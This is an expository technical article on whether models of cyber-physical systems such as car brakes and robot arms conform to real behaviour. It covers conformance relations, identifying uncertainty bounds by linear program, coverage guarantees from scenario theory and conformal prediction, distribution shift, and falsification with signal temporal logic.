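This weakness hardly affects their clearest result. They compared a detailed model of a Toyota engine system with a simplified one built for formal analysis, which its makers had presented as representative. The requirements set time limits for the mixture of air and fuel to reach its working range after start-up. The observed gap was 1.00 in every test, which means that practically all runs of one model met some time limit that practically no runs of the other met. The detailed model usually took longer,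 so a time limit proved for the simplified model might not hold for the detailed one. In a second comparison, large neural networks that steer a car back to the middle of its lane conformed to the conventional controller they imitated, but a small network could fail to conform.

Probabilistic conformance is too weak to transfer a guarantee that something never happens from the model to the real system. If the model car always stops in time and the real car conforms with c = 0.01, the real car may still hit the obstacle in almost one run in a hundred.

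### Tolerances measured on recorded runs

To loosen a requirement safely, engineers need an upper limit on the distance between system and model that holds for every input and condition the system will meet. Recordings give only the largest distance observed so far, which is a lower bound on the true maximum. Dry-road stops might give an ε of 1 m, but the 60 m stop on the wet road is 16.7 m longer than any in the model. The true ε is therefore at least 16.7 m, and a requirement loosened by that much permits a crash.

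Abbas and colleagues search for inputs that make the distance as large as possible, which raises the lower bound, but they describe their method as "best effort". Testing under a limited set of conditions can be misleading. Wang and colleagues cite Volkswagen's emissions software as a well-known case of non-conformance. The software behaved differently in laboratory tests and on the road, so no number of laboratory runs would have revealed the difference.

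Measurements on a single component can also understate the distance for the whole machine. Suppose a new brake controller gives nearly the same commands as the verified one when both receive the same inputs. In the car, a slightly different command changes the speed, which changes the controller's next input, so small differences can build up. *Towards composition of conformant systems* (Abbas and Fainekos, 2015) proves a small-gain theorem that gives conditions under which the feedback loop still conforms. Roughly, the loop must shrink differences. If each pass around the loop halves a difference while the controller adds a new error of 0.1 m/s, the total never exceeds 0.2 m/s. The total can grow without limit if each pass enlarges the difference instead.

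Engineers can also start from the requirement and work out how much model error it can tolerate. *Tolerance of Reinforcement Learning Controllers against Deviations in Cyber Physical Systems* (2024) describes a search for small changes in a system's dynamics that make it violate a requirement, applied to controllers trained by trial and error. With the longest delay, the car reaches the obstacle if its braking falls to 5 m/s², since 10 + 400/10 = 50 m. The engineers can then focus their tests on conditions that might reduce braking that much, such as rain, ice or worn tyres.

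## Widening a model until it contains the recorded behaviour

So far the braking model has assumed that the car brakes at between 6 and 8 m/s². Engineers can also derive such a range from recordings. They start from a nominal model, which predicts one trace for each input, and add bounded uncertainty where they expect the prediction to be inaccurate. Then they look for the smallest bounds for which the model allows every recorded run. Althoff points out in *Checking and Establishing Reachset Conformance in CORA 2023* (2023) that conformance would be almost trivial to achieve if the bounds did not have to be small.

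### One wet stop

Suppose engineers record ten stops from 20 m/s on dry roads. Braking is steady during each stop, but varies between stops from 6.3 to 7.6 m/s², with an average of 7. Ordinary fitting minimises an average error, usually the mean squared difference between prediction and measurement, so here it gives a model with constant braking of 7 m/s². Identification for conformance gives a model that allows the whole range. The engineers then record an eleventh stop, on a wet road, with braking of 4 m/s².

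| Recordings | Fitted braking | Its stopping distance | Conformant range | Its longest stopping distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten dry stops | 7.0 m/s² | 38.6 m | 6.3 to 7.6 m/s² | 41.7 m |
| Ten dry stops and one wet | 6.7 m/s² | 39.7 m | 4.0 to 7.6 m/s² | 60 m |

All distances include the longest delay, half a second. The wet stop adds about a metre to the fitted model's prediction, because it is only one of eleven runs, but it adds 18 m to the conformant model's worst case. The proof that the car stops within 50 m therefore fails, rightly.

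Rausch and Oehlerking describe the difference as a hard yes-or-no decision instead of a soft cost. With a hard decision, one bad recording can determine the result. A faulty speedometer that made a stop on a dry road look like braking at 4 m/s² would widen the model just as much as the rain did. Engineers who delete the unusual run are assuming that the sensor was at fault, and the method gives them no way to check.

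They could also keep two models, one for dry roads and one for wet, and prove a lower speed safe for the wet one. The car would then have to recognise a wet road before choosing its speed, and the proof would depend on that too.

Tang and Althoff (2024), in *Efficiently Obtaining Reachset Conformance for the Formal Analysis of Robotic Contact Tasks*, report a real case similar to the wet stop. Their robot arm pressed down on a wooden board, so they modelled it as a hybrid system with one mode for free motion and one for contact. They split each recording at the moment of contact, identified the two modes separately, and also added uncertainty to the switch between them. A model built from ten runs at impact speeds of 0.1 and 0.2 m/s also contained new runs at three speeds in between. It did not contain runs at 0.25 m/s, where the impact tilted the robot's mounting. Adding a single run at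 that speed gave a model that contained the other runs at 0.25 m/s too, but its allowance for error in the contact force grew from about 154 to 240 newtons. This is a serious drawback because they wanted to use such models to check that the force stays below 300 newtons.

### How a linear program finds the bounds

Rausch and Oehlerking widened their models with an algorithm that starts with no uncertainty, computes the reachable sets and looks for a recorded point outside them. If it finds one, it adds a fixed amount of uncertainty in the direction of that point and recomputes the sets. It stops once the sets contain every recording, but the uncertainty bounds may be larger than necessary.

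*Guarantees for Real Robotic Systems* (2021) showed that for linear models, in which effects are proportional to their causes and add up, the size of the reachable sets and the conditions for containing the recordings are both linear in the bounds. Finding the best bounds is therefore a linear program, which means minimising a weighted sum subject to linear equations and inequalities. Standard software finds the true minimum, even with thousands of unknowns.

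A small example shows how this works. A car is braking from 20 m/s, and its speedometer gives one reading per second. With a nominal deceleration of 7 m/s², the model predicts 13 m/s after one second and 6 m/s after two. The actual readings are 13.2 and 7.2 m/s, which are 0.2 and 1.2 m/s too high. The engineers allow for two kinds of error. The braking may differ from 7 m/s² by up to a, with a new value each second, and the speedometer may be off by up to b. Braking errors accumulate, so the model's output can deviate by a + b after one second and by 2a + b after two. Reachset conformance requires

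a + b ≥ 0.2 and 2a + b ≥ 1.2,

and the program minimises the sum of the two deviations, 3a + 2b. The answer is a = 0.6 and b = 0, so the model brakes at anything from 6.4 to 7.6 m/s² and has a perfect speedometer.

This model contains both readings but cannot produce them in one run. To be at 7.2 m/s after two seconds, it has to brake at 6.4 m/s² throughout, which puts it at 13.6 m/s after one second, when the reading was 13.2. Under trace conformance, one run must explain both readings. Let w₁ and w₂ be the changes in speed caused by the braking error in each second, and e₁ and e₂ the speedometer errors. The conditions become

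w₁ + e₁ = 0.2 and w₁ + w₂ + e₂ = 1.2,

with w₁ and w₂ between −a and a, and e₁ and e₂ between −b and b. These are still linear. The best bounds are now a ≈ 0.47 and b ≈ 0.27, and the sum of the deviations rises by 7%, from 1.8 to 1.93.

ConfID, the method of Lützow and colleagues, widens models with many states until they contain the recorded behaviour. Each uncertainty set has a fixed shape, such as a box, and a scaling factor α for each of its directions. A deviation in one direction equals α times some number λ between −1 and 1. Because α and λ are both unknown, their product is not linear, so ConfID replaces it with a single unknown β and requires −α ≤ β ≤ α.

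The three conformance relations differ only in how they use these β's. Reachset conformance uses a separate set for each time step, while trace conformance uses one set for the whole run. Simulation conformance restarts the model from the measured state at every step and requires that it can reach the next measured state and output. Using a single set makes trace conformance both stricter than reachset conformance and quicker to compute. For 200 quadrotor runs of 20 steps each, the trace program took about 5 seconds on average and the reachset program took 98.

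Most machines are nonlinear. *Reachset-Conformant System Identification* had already extended the linear program to nonlinear models, and ConfID handles them for all three relations. It replaces the model with a linear approximation around the predicted course of each run, computes a bound on the approximation error, and adds this bound to the uncertainty of the original model. The original model can then produce every behaviour the approximation can. When Lützow and colleagues left out this bound, their simulation-conformant quadrotor models reproduced about 90% of runs under weak disturbances and 70% under strong ones. With the bound included, the models reproduced every run used for identification and about 96% of new ones, but their reachable sets were 7 to 30% larger.

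### Choosing where the uncertainty goes

The program finds the smallest bounds for the engineers' choice of nominal model and of where to add uncertainty, and a different choice may give a much better or worse model. Suppose the engineers record only the car's speed, fix the braking at 7 m/s² and put all the uncertainty in the delay. They can still make the model reachset-conformant to the wet stop, because a car that starts braking late is also going fast at any given moment. But this requires delays of up to 2.6 s, so the model allows a car to cruise for 2.6 s before braking and take 81 m to stop, which is unlike anything in the recordings. Trace conformance is impossible with this choice, because no delay makes a car that brakes at 7 m/s² slow down at a steady 4 m/s². The program then has no solution, so the engineers know to add uncertainty elsewhere.

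The centre of the range matters as well. ConfID keeps its sets centred on the nominal model. With a nominal value of 7 m/s², the wet stop forces a deviation of 3 m/s² in both directions, so the model also allows braking at 10 m/s², harder than any recorded stop. This is harmless in a proof about the obstacle ahead, but not in one about the car behind. Althoff's linear program for linear systems can shift the sets as well as scale them, which gives the range of 4.0 to 7.6 m/s² in the table above. He also used it with shapes other than boxes. For pedestrians recorded on a street in Zurich, he gave the set of possible accelerations 20 evenly spread directions, since people can speed up or swerve in any of them.

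### Tests on a car and a robot arm

Rausch and Oehlerking used recordings of an automated Volkswagen Passat. It drove a single lane change, a double lane change, a faster double lane change and a slalom, five times each, at 10 m/s and with sideways acceleration of up to 2 m/s². The runs lasted 14 seconds on average and covered about 3 km in total. The nominal model combined the car's steering controller with a bicycle model, which merges each pair of wheels into one. They added uncertainty to the rates of change of the car's two position coordinates and of its heading.

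The project's earlier method had produced conformant models for only two specific manoeuvres, and their reachable sets were very large. With the loop described above, Rausch and Oehlerking obtained a single model that contained all the recordings. A later analysis of the same data replaced the loop with Bayesian optimisation. Testing each set of three bounds requires a slow computation of reachable sets, so this method uses a statistical estimate from earlier trials to pick the most promising bounds to try next. The estimate showed that more uncertainty in sideways position could make up for less in heading, and vice versa, so the recordings alone were not enough to tell which of the two was wrong. The best model located the car to within a range of 0.22 m sideways and 0.47 m lengthways, which is narrow enough to be useful because a sideways range of more than half a metre could put the car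 in the next lane.

The method set the bounds to contain these recordings, so containing them is no evidence about other runs. The recordings also include no hard braking or speeds above about 10 m/s, and the model may be wrong in those conditions.

Lützow and colleagues did test ConfID on new runs. In each of 50 repetitions, they identified models from 200 runs and tested them on 100 others. Besides the quadrotor, they used a simulated pendulum 5% longer than its nominal model and half-second windows of measured data from a KUKA industrial robot. The reachset-conformant pendulum models contained 99% of the new runs moment by moment but, like those for the quadrotor, reproduced none of the new traces. The trace-conformant pendulum models reproduced 98% of the new traces, but only 5% when the internal states also had to match. The simulation-conformant models reproduced 99% even with that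 requirement.

A plausible explanation for the zero is that the model contained no sensor error. The reachset program may set the sensor error to zero if some other uncertainty already makes the sets wide enough, as in the speedometer example. A model without sensor error cannot follow the jitter of real measurements, and Lützow and colleagues counted a trace as reproduced only if a numerical search could match it to within a millionth. The model's reachable sets can still be good enough for a safety proof.

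A simpler method, which draws a box around the largest prediction errors at each step and rescales it on held-back runs, did worse than ConfID. For the quadrotor, its sets were 30% larger and it reproduced 91% of new traces, compared with 97% for ConfID. ConfID had trouble with the robot, whose friction changes abruptly near standstill. For the simulation-conformant models, the bound on the approximation error grew without limit over several steps, so some of the robot results hold only for the linear approximation.

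### A brake in wet and corroded condition

Friction is also the main source of uncertainty in the study closest to the car example. In *Compositional Reachset-Conformant Modeling for Managing Uncertainty in the Development of Cyber-Physical Systems*, Lützow, Urbano and colleagues (2026) recorded eight stops of a car brake on a test bench. Before each one, they ran in the disc and pads with 20 milder stops. Then they braked once from the equivalent of 100 km/h at a commanded pressure of 54 bar and recorded pressure and braking torque for 1.5 seconds. The stops differed in temperature and surface condition. Water sprayed onto the brake during one recorded stop and during the run-in for another. Before a third, the disc had corroded over several days in storage.

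Ordinary fitting gave a different model for each stop. One parameter, which sets how strongly the pressure responds to the command, ranged from 2.2 to 4.1. When the researchers fitted one model to six of the stops together, its mean squared pressure error was more than seven times that of the worst individual fit. Building a separate model for every combination of their temperature and surface classes would require 96 rounds of measurement and fitting.

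They instead used a linear program to widen the joint model around the same six stops. The widened model contained all six, as well as the two stops they had held back. But the held-back stops were both dry and at moderate temperature, while the wet, corroded and hot stops were among the six used for identification. The test therefore shows that a model widened for harsh conditions also covers ordinary ones. A harder test would be whether a model widened for ordinary conditions covers harsh ones, as it must when the car first drives in rain.

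The program widened the bounds on the pressure response and on the readings of pressure and torque, but not on the friction coefficient. An error in friction changes the torque in proportion to the pressure, whereas an error in the torque reading has the same size at any pressure. Because every stop used 54 bar, the two errors would look the same in the recordings. At a higher pressure, a constant allowance for the torque reading might be too small to cover a wet disc. Lützow and colleagues say that practical use would require many more test cases and, in particular, varied commands.

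### Updating the model after a design change

Engineers often change a machine after they have modelled it. In the brake study, the researchers doubled the gain of the pressure controller and recorded a ninth stop. The pressure now rose faster, and between 0.2 and 0.4 seconds it left the old model's reachable sets. To repair the model, they kept its equations and recomputed only its uncertainty set, from the new recording and the old set W. The new set W′ had to satisfy

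W′ ⊇ λW,

where λ is a number from 0 to 1 that says how far to trust the old data. With λ = 1 the set can only grow, so the model still contains all the old recordings. With λ = 0 the engineers start again from the new ones. The researchers chose 0.99, because they had a single new run and did not expect the faster controller to reduce the uncertainty by much. The bound on the pressure response rose from 1.30 to 1.71, and the bound on the torque reading from 0.27 to 0.73.

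The effect of a λ just below 1 builds up over repeated updates. For the car, a nominal 7 m/s² with a deviation of 3 covers the wet stop. If every later recording is a dry stop and the engineers use λ = 0.99 each time, the deviation shrinks by 1% per update. After 41 updates, the weakest braking in the model is just above 5 m/s², and the proof for 50 m succeeds again, even though the road will be just as slippery the next time it rains. The study recommends λ = 1 as long as the target system has not changed. Even after a change of controller, the old recordings of wet roads may be worth keeping.

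Sometimes engineers must judge a change before they have any new recordings. The study recommends enlarging the uncertainty set by a margin based on experience and repeating the safety proof. The proof then depends on that estimated margin until measurements are available.

### Joining models of parts

A brake supplier may have recordings of its brakes long before the first prototype car exists. Lützow and colleagues prove in the brake study that if each part has a reachset-conformant model, connecting these models gives a reachset-conformant model of the whole system. The theorem covers three kinds of connection and any system built from them.

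In a serial connection, one part's output is the next part's input. The brake's hydraulic unit turns a command into pressure, and the disc and pads turn that pressure into torque. The real pressure always lies within the hydraulic model's reachable set, so if the friction model takes that whole set as its input, the real torque is among the values it can produce. In a parallel connection, parts share an input and something combines their outputs, and the same reasoning applies to each part. In a feedback loop, a part's output affects its own later input, so the proof goes forward one time step at a time. If the model has contained all outputs so far, it also contains the next input, and hence the next output.

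The theorem requires a bound on every distortion that a connection can introduce, for example through measurement or transmission errors, but engineers need not know exactly how the signal is distorted. Feedback must take at least one time step, since otherwise the step-by-step argument has no starting point. Each part's model must also be conformant for every starting state and every input that the part can meet once it is installed. If a supplier identifies a brake model from single stops with cool discs, the model does not meet this condition on a long descent, where repeated braking leaves the discs hot at the start of each stop.

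The theorem also requires each part of the model to pass on the set of possible values at each moment, so that the next part can receive any sequence of values from those sets. Simulation software usually passes on complete traces of the first model instead, and then the theorem can fail. For example, the earlier pendulum model, whose angle is either a at both steps or −a at both, is reachset-conformant to a real pendulum that goes from a to −a. If the next part computes the change in angle, the real result is −2a, but every trace of the pendulum model gives 0. For the brake, the two ways of connecting models agree because the torque in the friction model depends only on the pressure at that moment. Where a later part has memory, engineers have to pass on the sets or use trace-conformant models of the parts.

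To test the theorem, the researchers treated the hydraulic unit as a black box from a supplier. They trained a small neural network on its recorded commands and pressures, then used a linear program to widen the network until it contained every recorded pressure. They identified the friction model separately and joined the two. The combined model contained the measured torques, but its reachable sets were wider than those of the model they had identified for the whole brake at once. Some widening is normal, because each part's bounds must allow for its own worst case, even if the worst cases never occur together. However, the number of identifications grows more slowly when parts are identified separately. Three parts with four variants each need 12 identifications instead of 64.

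The theorem assumes the diagram of connections is correct. If heat from the car's motor warms the brake fluid but the diagram has no link from the motor to the brakes, each part's model can match everything its supplier measured even though the model of the whole car is wrong.

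## What a finite number of recordings can establish

A widened model contains every recorded stop, but the next stop may still fall outside it. Finite data therefore cannot certify any of the three conformance relations, as Lützow and colleagues note in their work on ConfID. Recordings can support a weaker claim about coverage, the probability that a new run of the target system lies within what the model allows. Even this claim holds only if new runs arise in the same way as the recorded ones.

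### How many runs for how much coverage

Suppose engineers record n stops and set the model's lower limit on braking to the weakest braking they saw. The next stop falls below this limit only if it is the weakest of all n + 1 stops. If the stops are exchangeable, meaning that every order of the same stops is equally probable, each is equally likely to be the weakest, so the next stop falls below the limit with probability 1/(n + 1), or 1% for 99 recorded stops. This result does not depend on whether braking strength follows a bell curve or any other particular distribution.

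A model that also has an upper limit can fail in two ways, so the probability doubles to 2/(n + 1). For the ten dry stops that gave the range of 6.3 to 7.6 m/s², expected coverage is at least 1 − 2/11, or about 82%.

The same reasoning works for a linear program that chooses d bounds. If its solution is unique, at most d of the runs determine it, in the sense that removing one of them would change the result. A new run that falls outside the model would have changed the result if the engineers had included it, so it would have been one of the at most d decisive runs among n + 1. Expected coverage is therefore at least

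1 − d/(n + 1).

This bound comes from scenario theory, which Calafiore and Campi introduced in the mid-2000s for designing controllers under uncertainty. The bound averages over all the sets of recordings the engineers might have obtained, so they may by chance record ten unusually similar stops and get a model with much lower coverage.

A second bound limits the risk of bad luck. With a single limit on braking, coverage is below 1 − ε only if all n recorded stops missed the weakest fraction ε of stops, which happens with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ. For d bounds, the corresponding result is

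P(coverage ≥ 1 − ε) ≥ 1 − Σ C(n, i) εⁱ (1 − ε)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed over i from 0 to d − 1,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i runs out of n. The right-hand side is called the confidence. ConfID's pendulum model has five bounds, for the starting angle, the starting speed, the torque, the disturbance and the sensor noise. With 500 recorded runs, its coverage is at least 95% with confidence above 1 − 10⁻⁶. Coverage of 98% at the same confidence takes about 1,160 runs.

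Raising confidence takes fewer extra runs than raising coverage. At 95% confidence, the engineers would still need about 180 runs for 95% coverage, so requiring near-certainty instead less than triples the number. Coverage of 99.9% at the higher confidence would take about 23,000 runs, because the number grows in proportion to 1/ε.

Lützow and colleagues tested both bounds on a simulated pendulum. They identified 200 models for each combination of the three conformance relations and four sample sizes (50, 100, 150 and 200 recordings), 2,400 in total, and tested each model on 1,000 new runs. Average coverage exceeded the first bound in every combination. Five models fell below the second bound at 99% confidence, although the theory permits up to 24. The bounds were cautious mainly because fewer runs than expected determined the solution. For reachset and trace conformance, the average was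 between 2.2 and 2.7 runs instead of the expected five. Engineers can count these runs after solving the program and use a tighter bound based on that count.

The simulator drew the new runs from the same distribution as the recorded ones, so the experiment confirms the mathematics but not its main assumption.

Each additional bound in the model lowers the expected coverage that a given number of recordings can guarantee. For the industrial robot, separate bounds on every torque, disturbance and sensor error would have required at least 24 parameters, and 200 recordings would then guarantee an expected coverage of at most 88%. The researchers tied some of these errors together in fixed proportions and left out others, which reduced the number of parameters to seven for reachset and trace conformance and raised the guarantee to 96.5%.

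### Conformal prediction

Statisticians separately arrived at much the same arithmetic through conformal prediction. In its most common form, split conformal prediction, engineers fit a model to part of their data and choose a score for how far a run deviates from the model's prediction. They then score n further runs and use the highest score as the limit. A new run's score exceeds the limit with probability at most 1/(n + 1), by the same argument as for the weakest stop. *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction* (2023) proves that split conformal prediction is a special case of scenario optimisation.

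Engineers can also use conformal prediction to calculate how much coverage they lose by ignoring outliers. If they decide in advance to disregard the four highest of 99 scores, expected coverage falls from 99% to 95%. One faulty speedometer then no longer widens the whole model. But if the four highest scores came from the only four stops on wet roads, the engineers would drop all four and could still correctly claim 95% coverage for a model that contains no wet stop.

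Splitting the data can leave few runs for calibration, and the resulting limit then depends heavily on which runs those are. ConfID avoids this by using every run to set all the bounds together. With 200 runs of the simulated quadrotor and 16 bounds, engineers can match ConfID's expected coverage of 92% by fitting on 188 runs and calibrating a single scale factor on the other 12. But the confidence that coverage exceeds 90% is then 72%, compared with 86% for ConfID. In 50 repetitions, ConfID's coverage never fell below 90%, while the split version's did in up to 12 of them. *Multi-Variable Conformal Prediction* (Lützow, Garatti and colleagues, 2026) extends ConfID's approach to prediction in general and allows for outliers.

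### What the brake recordings guarantee

In the brake study, Lützow and colleagues used the linear program to choose six bounds from six recorded stops, so expected coverage is at least 1 − 6/7, or about 14%. The model that joins the neural network for the hydraulic unit to the friction model has 18 + 3 = 21 bounds and uses eight stops. The formula then gives 1 − 21/9, which is negative, so there is no guarantee. By the same formula, guaranteeing an expected coverage of 99% with six bounds takes 599 stops.

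Even the 14% is generous, because the bound assumes that engineers fixed the nominal model beforehand, but the researchers fitted it to the same six stops. They also chose the test conditions deliberately instead of sampling them from stops in traffic. That choice makes the recordings more valuable as engineering evidence, since a model that contains a wet stop and a corroded disc has passed a harder test than one that contains six ordinary stops, but the formula gives 14% in both cases.

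The study also proves that a model joined from models of parts has the same guaranteed expected coverage as a single model of the whole brake with the same total number of bounds. If the hydraulic model has d₁ bounds, the friction model has d₂, and each is based on n recordings, the joined model has an expected coverage of at least 1 − (d₁ + d₂)/(n + 1). This is because the joined model can miss a run only if at least one part's model misses it, and the probability of that is at most the sum of the parts' probabilities of missing it, even if the misses are related. With 599 recordings, four bounds for the hydraulics and two for the friction, the expected coverage is at least 1 − (4 + 2)/600 = 99%.

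For this to hold, each part's recordings must be exchangeable with what the part will undergo in a new run of the complete system. A supplier that tests a brake with a command sequence of its own choosing does not meet this condition. The study suggests making the recordings consistent where the parts meet, so that the friction tests use the pressures the hydraulic unit produced. This removes some of the benefit of testing parts early, because the supplier has to know, before the car exists, how often its drivers will brake hard.

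### Errors over many steps

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes equipping AI systems with a world model, a safety specification and a verifier that proves the system meets the specification in the model. The paper argues that a guarantee can take the model's errors into account, as part of its reply to the objection that the world is too complex to model accurately enough. Suppose the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps (n here counts steps, not recordings). A system that is provably safe in the model for n steps is then safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ.

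The table applies this formula to 10,000 steps, which a car making ten decisions a second completes in 17 minutes. The last column gives the number of independent samples, all free of model errors, that engineers need to show with 95% confidence that ε is this small. If the true error probability were ε, N samples would all be free of errors with probability (1 − ε)ᴺ, which drops below 5% when N is about 3/ε.

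| Error probability per step (ε) | Guaranteed safety over 10,000 steps | Error-free samples needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁴ | 37% | 30,000 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 90% | 300,000 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 99% | 3 million |
| 10⁻⁷ | 99.9% | 30 million |

Thirty million steps of a tenth of a second each take only 35 days of driving, but successive steps are not independent. A road that is wet now will still be wet a tenth of a second later, and 35 dry days in July contain almost no information about rain. Engineers can avoid this problem by counting whole drives instead of steps. If 3,000 independent drives of 10,000 steps each show no model error, engineers can conclude with 95% confidence that at least 99.9% of such drives are free of model errors. This takes the same amount of driving but requires only the drives to be independent.

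The formula also requires that, at each step, ε limit the probability of an error given that no error has occurred so far. A limit on the average over all steps is not enough. If every drive contained exactly one error, at a random step, the error probability at each step would be 10⁻⁴, but no drive would be free of errors. If engineers don't know how errors depend on one another, they can guarantee only a probability of 1 − nε that a drive is free of errors, which is zero for ε = 10⁻⁴ and 99.9% for ε = 10⁻⁷. Dependence can also make error-free drives more common. If the model is wrong throughout one drive in 10,000 and right in all the others, the average error probability is again 10⁻⁴, but 99.99% of drives are free of errors. In every case, ε has to hold in the situations the AI system brings about, including those it reaches by exploiting errors in the model.

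Software engineers did the same calculation decades earlier. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Ricky Butler and George Finelli considered the extremely low failure rates required of flight-control software. To show a rate below 10⁻⁹ per hour with 95% confidence, a tester needs about 3 billion hours without failure, or 340,000 years on one machine. Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini similarly concluded in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993) that if a system has run for some time without failure and nothing else is known about it, the chance that it will run equally long again without failure is only about one half.

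By this standard, Dalrymple and colleagues are optimistic when they say in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* that a self-driving car that covers a million miles without intervention probably has a failure rate below one per million miles. A car with exactly that failure rate would have a 37% chance of completing the test without a failure. At 95% confidence, the test shows only that the rate is below three per million miles.

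They also describe how redundancy can strengthen a guarantee. If two detectors each fail independently once in a thousand cases, they fail together once in a million. Butler and Finelli had examined the same idea for separately written versions of a program. They argued that experiments cannot establish independence at such low failure rates, since a tester would have to observe the very rare cases in which both fail. In a car, fog may impair both the camera and the laser scanner.

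### When conditions change

All these figures depend on the recordings coming from the same distribution that the machine meets in use. If engineers design their tests to push the machine to its limits, the bound holds for such tests, not for normal operation. If they record 599 stops in a dry summer and fit an upper and a lower limit on braking, expected coverage is 99.7% for stops in a dry summer but may be zero on a day when every road is wet.

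Dalrymple and colleagues expect the distribution of situations to shift. Human drivers may become more aggressive around self-driving cars once they are used to them, and powerful AI is likely to create unprecedented situations. They conclude that strong guarantees need a world model and cannot rest on tests alone. However, if developers estimate the model's error probability from recordings, they again assume that future situations will follow the same distribution as the recorded ones.

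Using the results of a calibration can itself cause a shift. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) considers groups of machines that adjust their safety margins to the prediction errors they have recorded. New margins change how the machines move, which changes the errors, so the original guarantee may no longer hold.

A system can remain safe under a distribution shift. In *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios*, Lin, Dutta and colleagues (2025) trained a small neural network to balance a pole on a cart, then varied gravity and the pole's length and mass. Many of the resulting runs were very improbable under the training distribution, but the network often kept the pole upright. It performed well when the mass changed and worse when gravity was stronger.

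When conditions change, provable guarantees are extremely hard to give without assuming some link between the old distribution and the new one, according to *Adversarially and Distributionally Robust Virtual Energy Storage Systems via the Scenario Approach* (2025). Most recent methods therefore assume a limit on how far the distribution can shift.

The Wasserstein distance is a common measure of how far apart two distributions are. It is the smallest average distance that the runs of one distribution must move to turn it into the other. In *Data-driven Reachable Set Estimation with Tunable Adversarial and Wasserstein Distributional Guarantees*, Pantazis and Chong (2026) fit reachable sets with a safety margin R, counting a run as a failure if any run within distance R of it would leave the sets. If the distribution then shifts by at most μ, the bound on the probability that a new run leaves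 the sets rises by at most μ/R. This is because a run that was inside with the full margin must move more than R to leave, and if the average movement is μ, at most a fraction μ/R of the runs can move that far.

Suppose all the car's recorded stops were on dry roads, but in use one stop in a hundred is on a wet road and is 20 m longer. This changes the stopping distance by 0.2 m on average. With a margin of 2 m, the bound rises by 10 percentage points, although only 1% of stops have changed. To keep the increase to one point, the engineers need a margin of 20 m, and then they can no longer prove that the car stops within 50 m. The Wasserstein distance works better for small changes that affect many runs than for large, rare ones. In their simulation, Pantazis and Chong increased the spread of starting states and disturbances by about 5% and moved the averages slightly. Fewer runs left the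 sets than the bound allowed. They knew a limit on the shift because they had created it themselves.

For rare changes, it is better to compare the probabilities of the same events under both distributions. *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications* (2025) does this with a family of measures called f-divergences. One of these, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event. If it is at most 1%, coverage falls by at most one percentage point, however long the wet stops are. But if engineers can accept only 1% of failures and the distance may be 2%, no number of recordings is enough.

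*Conformal Prediction under Lévy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts* (Aolaritei, Jordan and colleagues, 2025) covers both kinds of change together. It sets one limit on how far most runs move and another on the share of runs that may change arbitrarily. If worn tyres lengthen most stops by up to 0.5 m and up to 1% of stops change in any way, engineers add 0.5 m to the limit on stopping distance and subtract one percentage point from coverage. The method remains valid even if that 1% is made up of wet stops that end in a crash.

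All three approaches require engineers to know in advance how large the shift can be. In the car example, they need to know how often it will rain and how much longer the stops will be, which the dry recordings did not show.

Lin and colleagues predict collisions of racing cars with adaptive conformal prediction, a method that assumes nothing about the distribution of the data. At each step, a program predicts a range and later checks whether the outcome fell inside it. The program widens its ranges after a miss and narrows them slightly after a hit. The long-run share of misses then approaches the target, whatever the conditions. With a target of 1%, 10,000 steps and a typical adjustment rate of 0.01, the share of misses is between 0 and 2%. But this guarantee covers only the average, so a hundred misses could all occur in the ten seconds when the car is braking in the rain. The method also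 needs the outcome of each prediction to adjust the next, so it cannot provide a guarantee before the car is on the road.

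## Searching for behaviour that refutes the model

Engineers who only record stops as they occur may wait years for one that refutes their model. Falsification is an automated search for a run that refutes the model or violates a requirement. To choose which inputs to try next, the search program needs a number that measures how close each run came to a violation.

### The robustness value

Signal temporal logic is closely related to metric temporal logic and is designed for measured quantities that change over time. Its basic statements compare a quantity with a limit, such as x ≤ 50. A program uses a few rules to calculate each requirement's robustness value from a trace.

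| Requirement | Robustness value |
|---|---|
| x ≤ 50 at time t | 50 − x(t) |
| Always φ, between times a and b | The smallest value of φ between a and b |
| Eventually φ, between times a and b | The largest value of φ between a and b |
| φ and ψ | The smaller of the two values |

A trace with a positive robustness value satisfies the requirement, and one with a negative value violates it. For "the car's position is always at most 50 m", the robustness value is the smallest distance left to the obstacle. The worst trace of the braking model ends at 43.3 m, so its value is +6.7 m. On the wet road the car needs 60 m to stop, so the value is −10 m in a simulation that lets it drive through the obstacle.

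Suppose the engineers also require the car to slow to 1 m/s or less within 4.5 s. The worst model car stops after 3.8 s, so the largest value of 1 − v is 1. The car on the wet road is still moving at 4 m/s after 4.5 s, so its largest value is −3. Joining the two requirements with "and" gives 1 for the model car and −10 for the car on the wet road.

The robustness value also measures how much error a result can tolerate. If one trace stops 6.7 m short of the obstacle, any other trace that is always less than 6.7 m from the first trace also stops in time.

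This logic makes it easy to limit a signal's values but hard to describe its shape, as Mandrioli, Yadav and Bianculli (2026) point out in *On the Time and Frequency Domain Representations of Signals for CPS Specification*. To forbid a car from weaving in its lane, an engineer has to describe the positions of a weaving car at several moments, and a slightly different wobble may satisfy the formula. Because the search tests only the formula, it may miss weaving that the engineer meant to forbid.

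### How the search works

An input that varies over time can take infinitely many forms, so engineers first describe it with a short list of numbers. In *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems*, Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak (2026) illustrate this with a widely used model of a car with an automatic transmission. The car must not exceed a speed of 120 in the first 20 seconds. Ten numbers describe the input. Seven are throttle settings and three are brake settings, spread over 50 seconds and joined by smooth curves.

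The program picks ten numbers, simulates the car, calculates the robustness value, and uses the results so far to pick the next ten. If the throttle is fully open at the first three settings and closed afterwards, the car reaches 119.6 within the 20 seconds, which gives a robustness value of +0.4. With full throttle throughout, the car reaches 120.2, which gives a value of −0.2, and the search ends.

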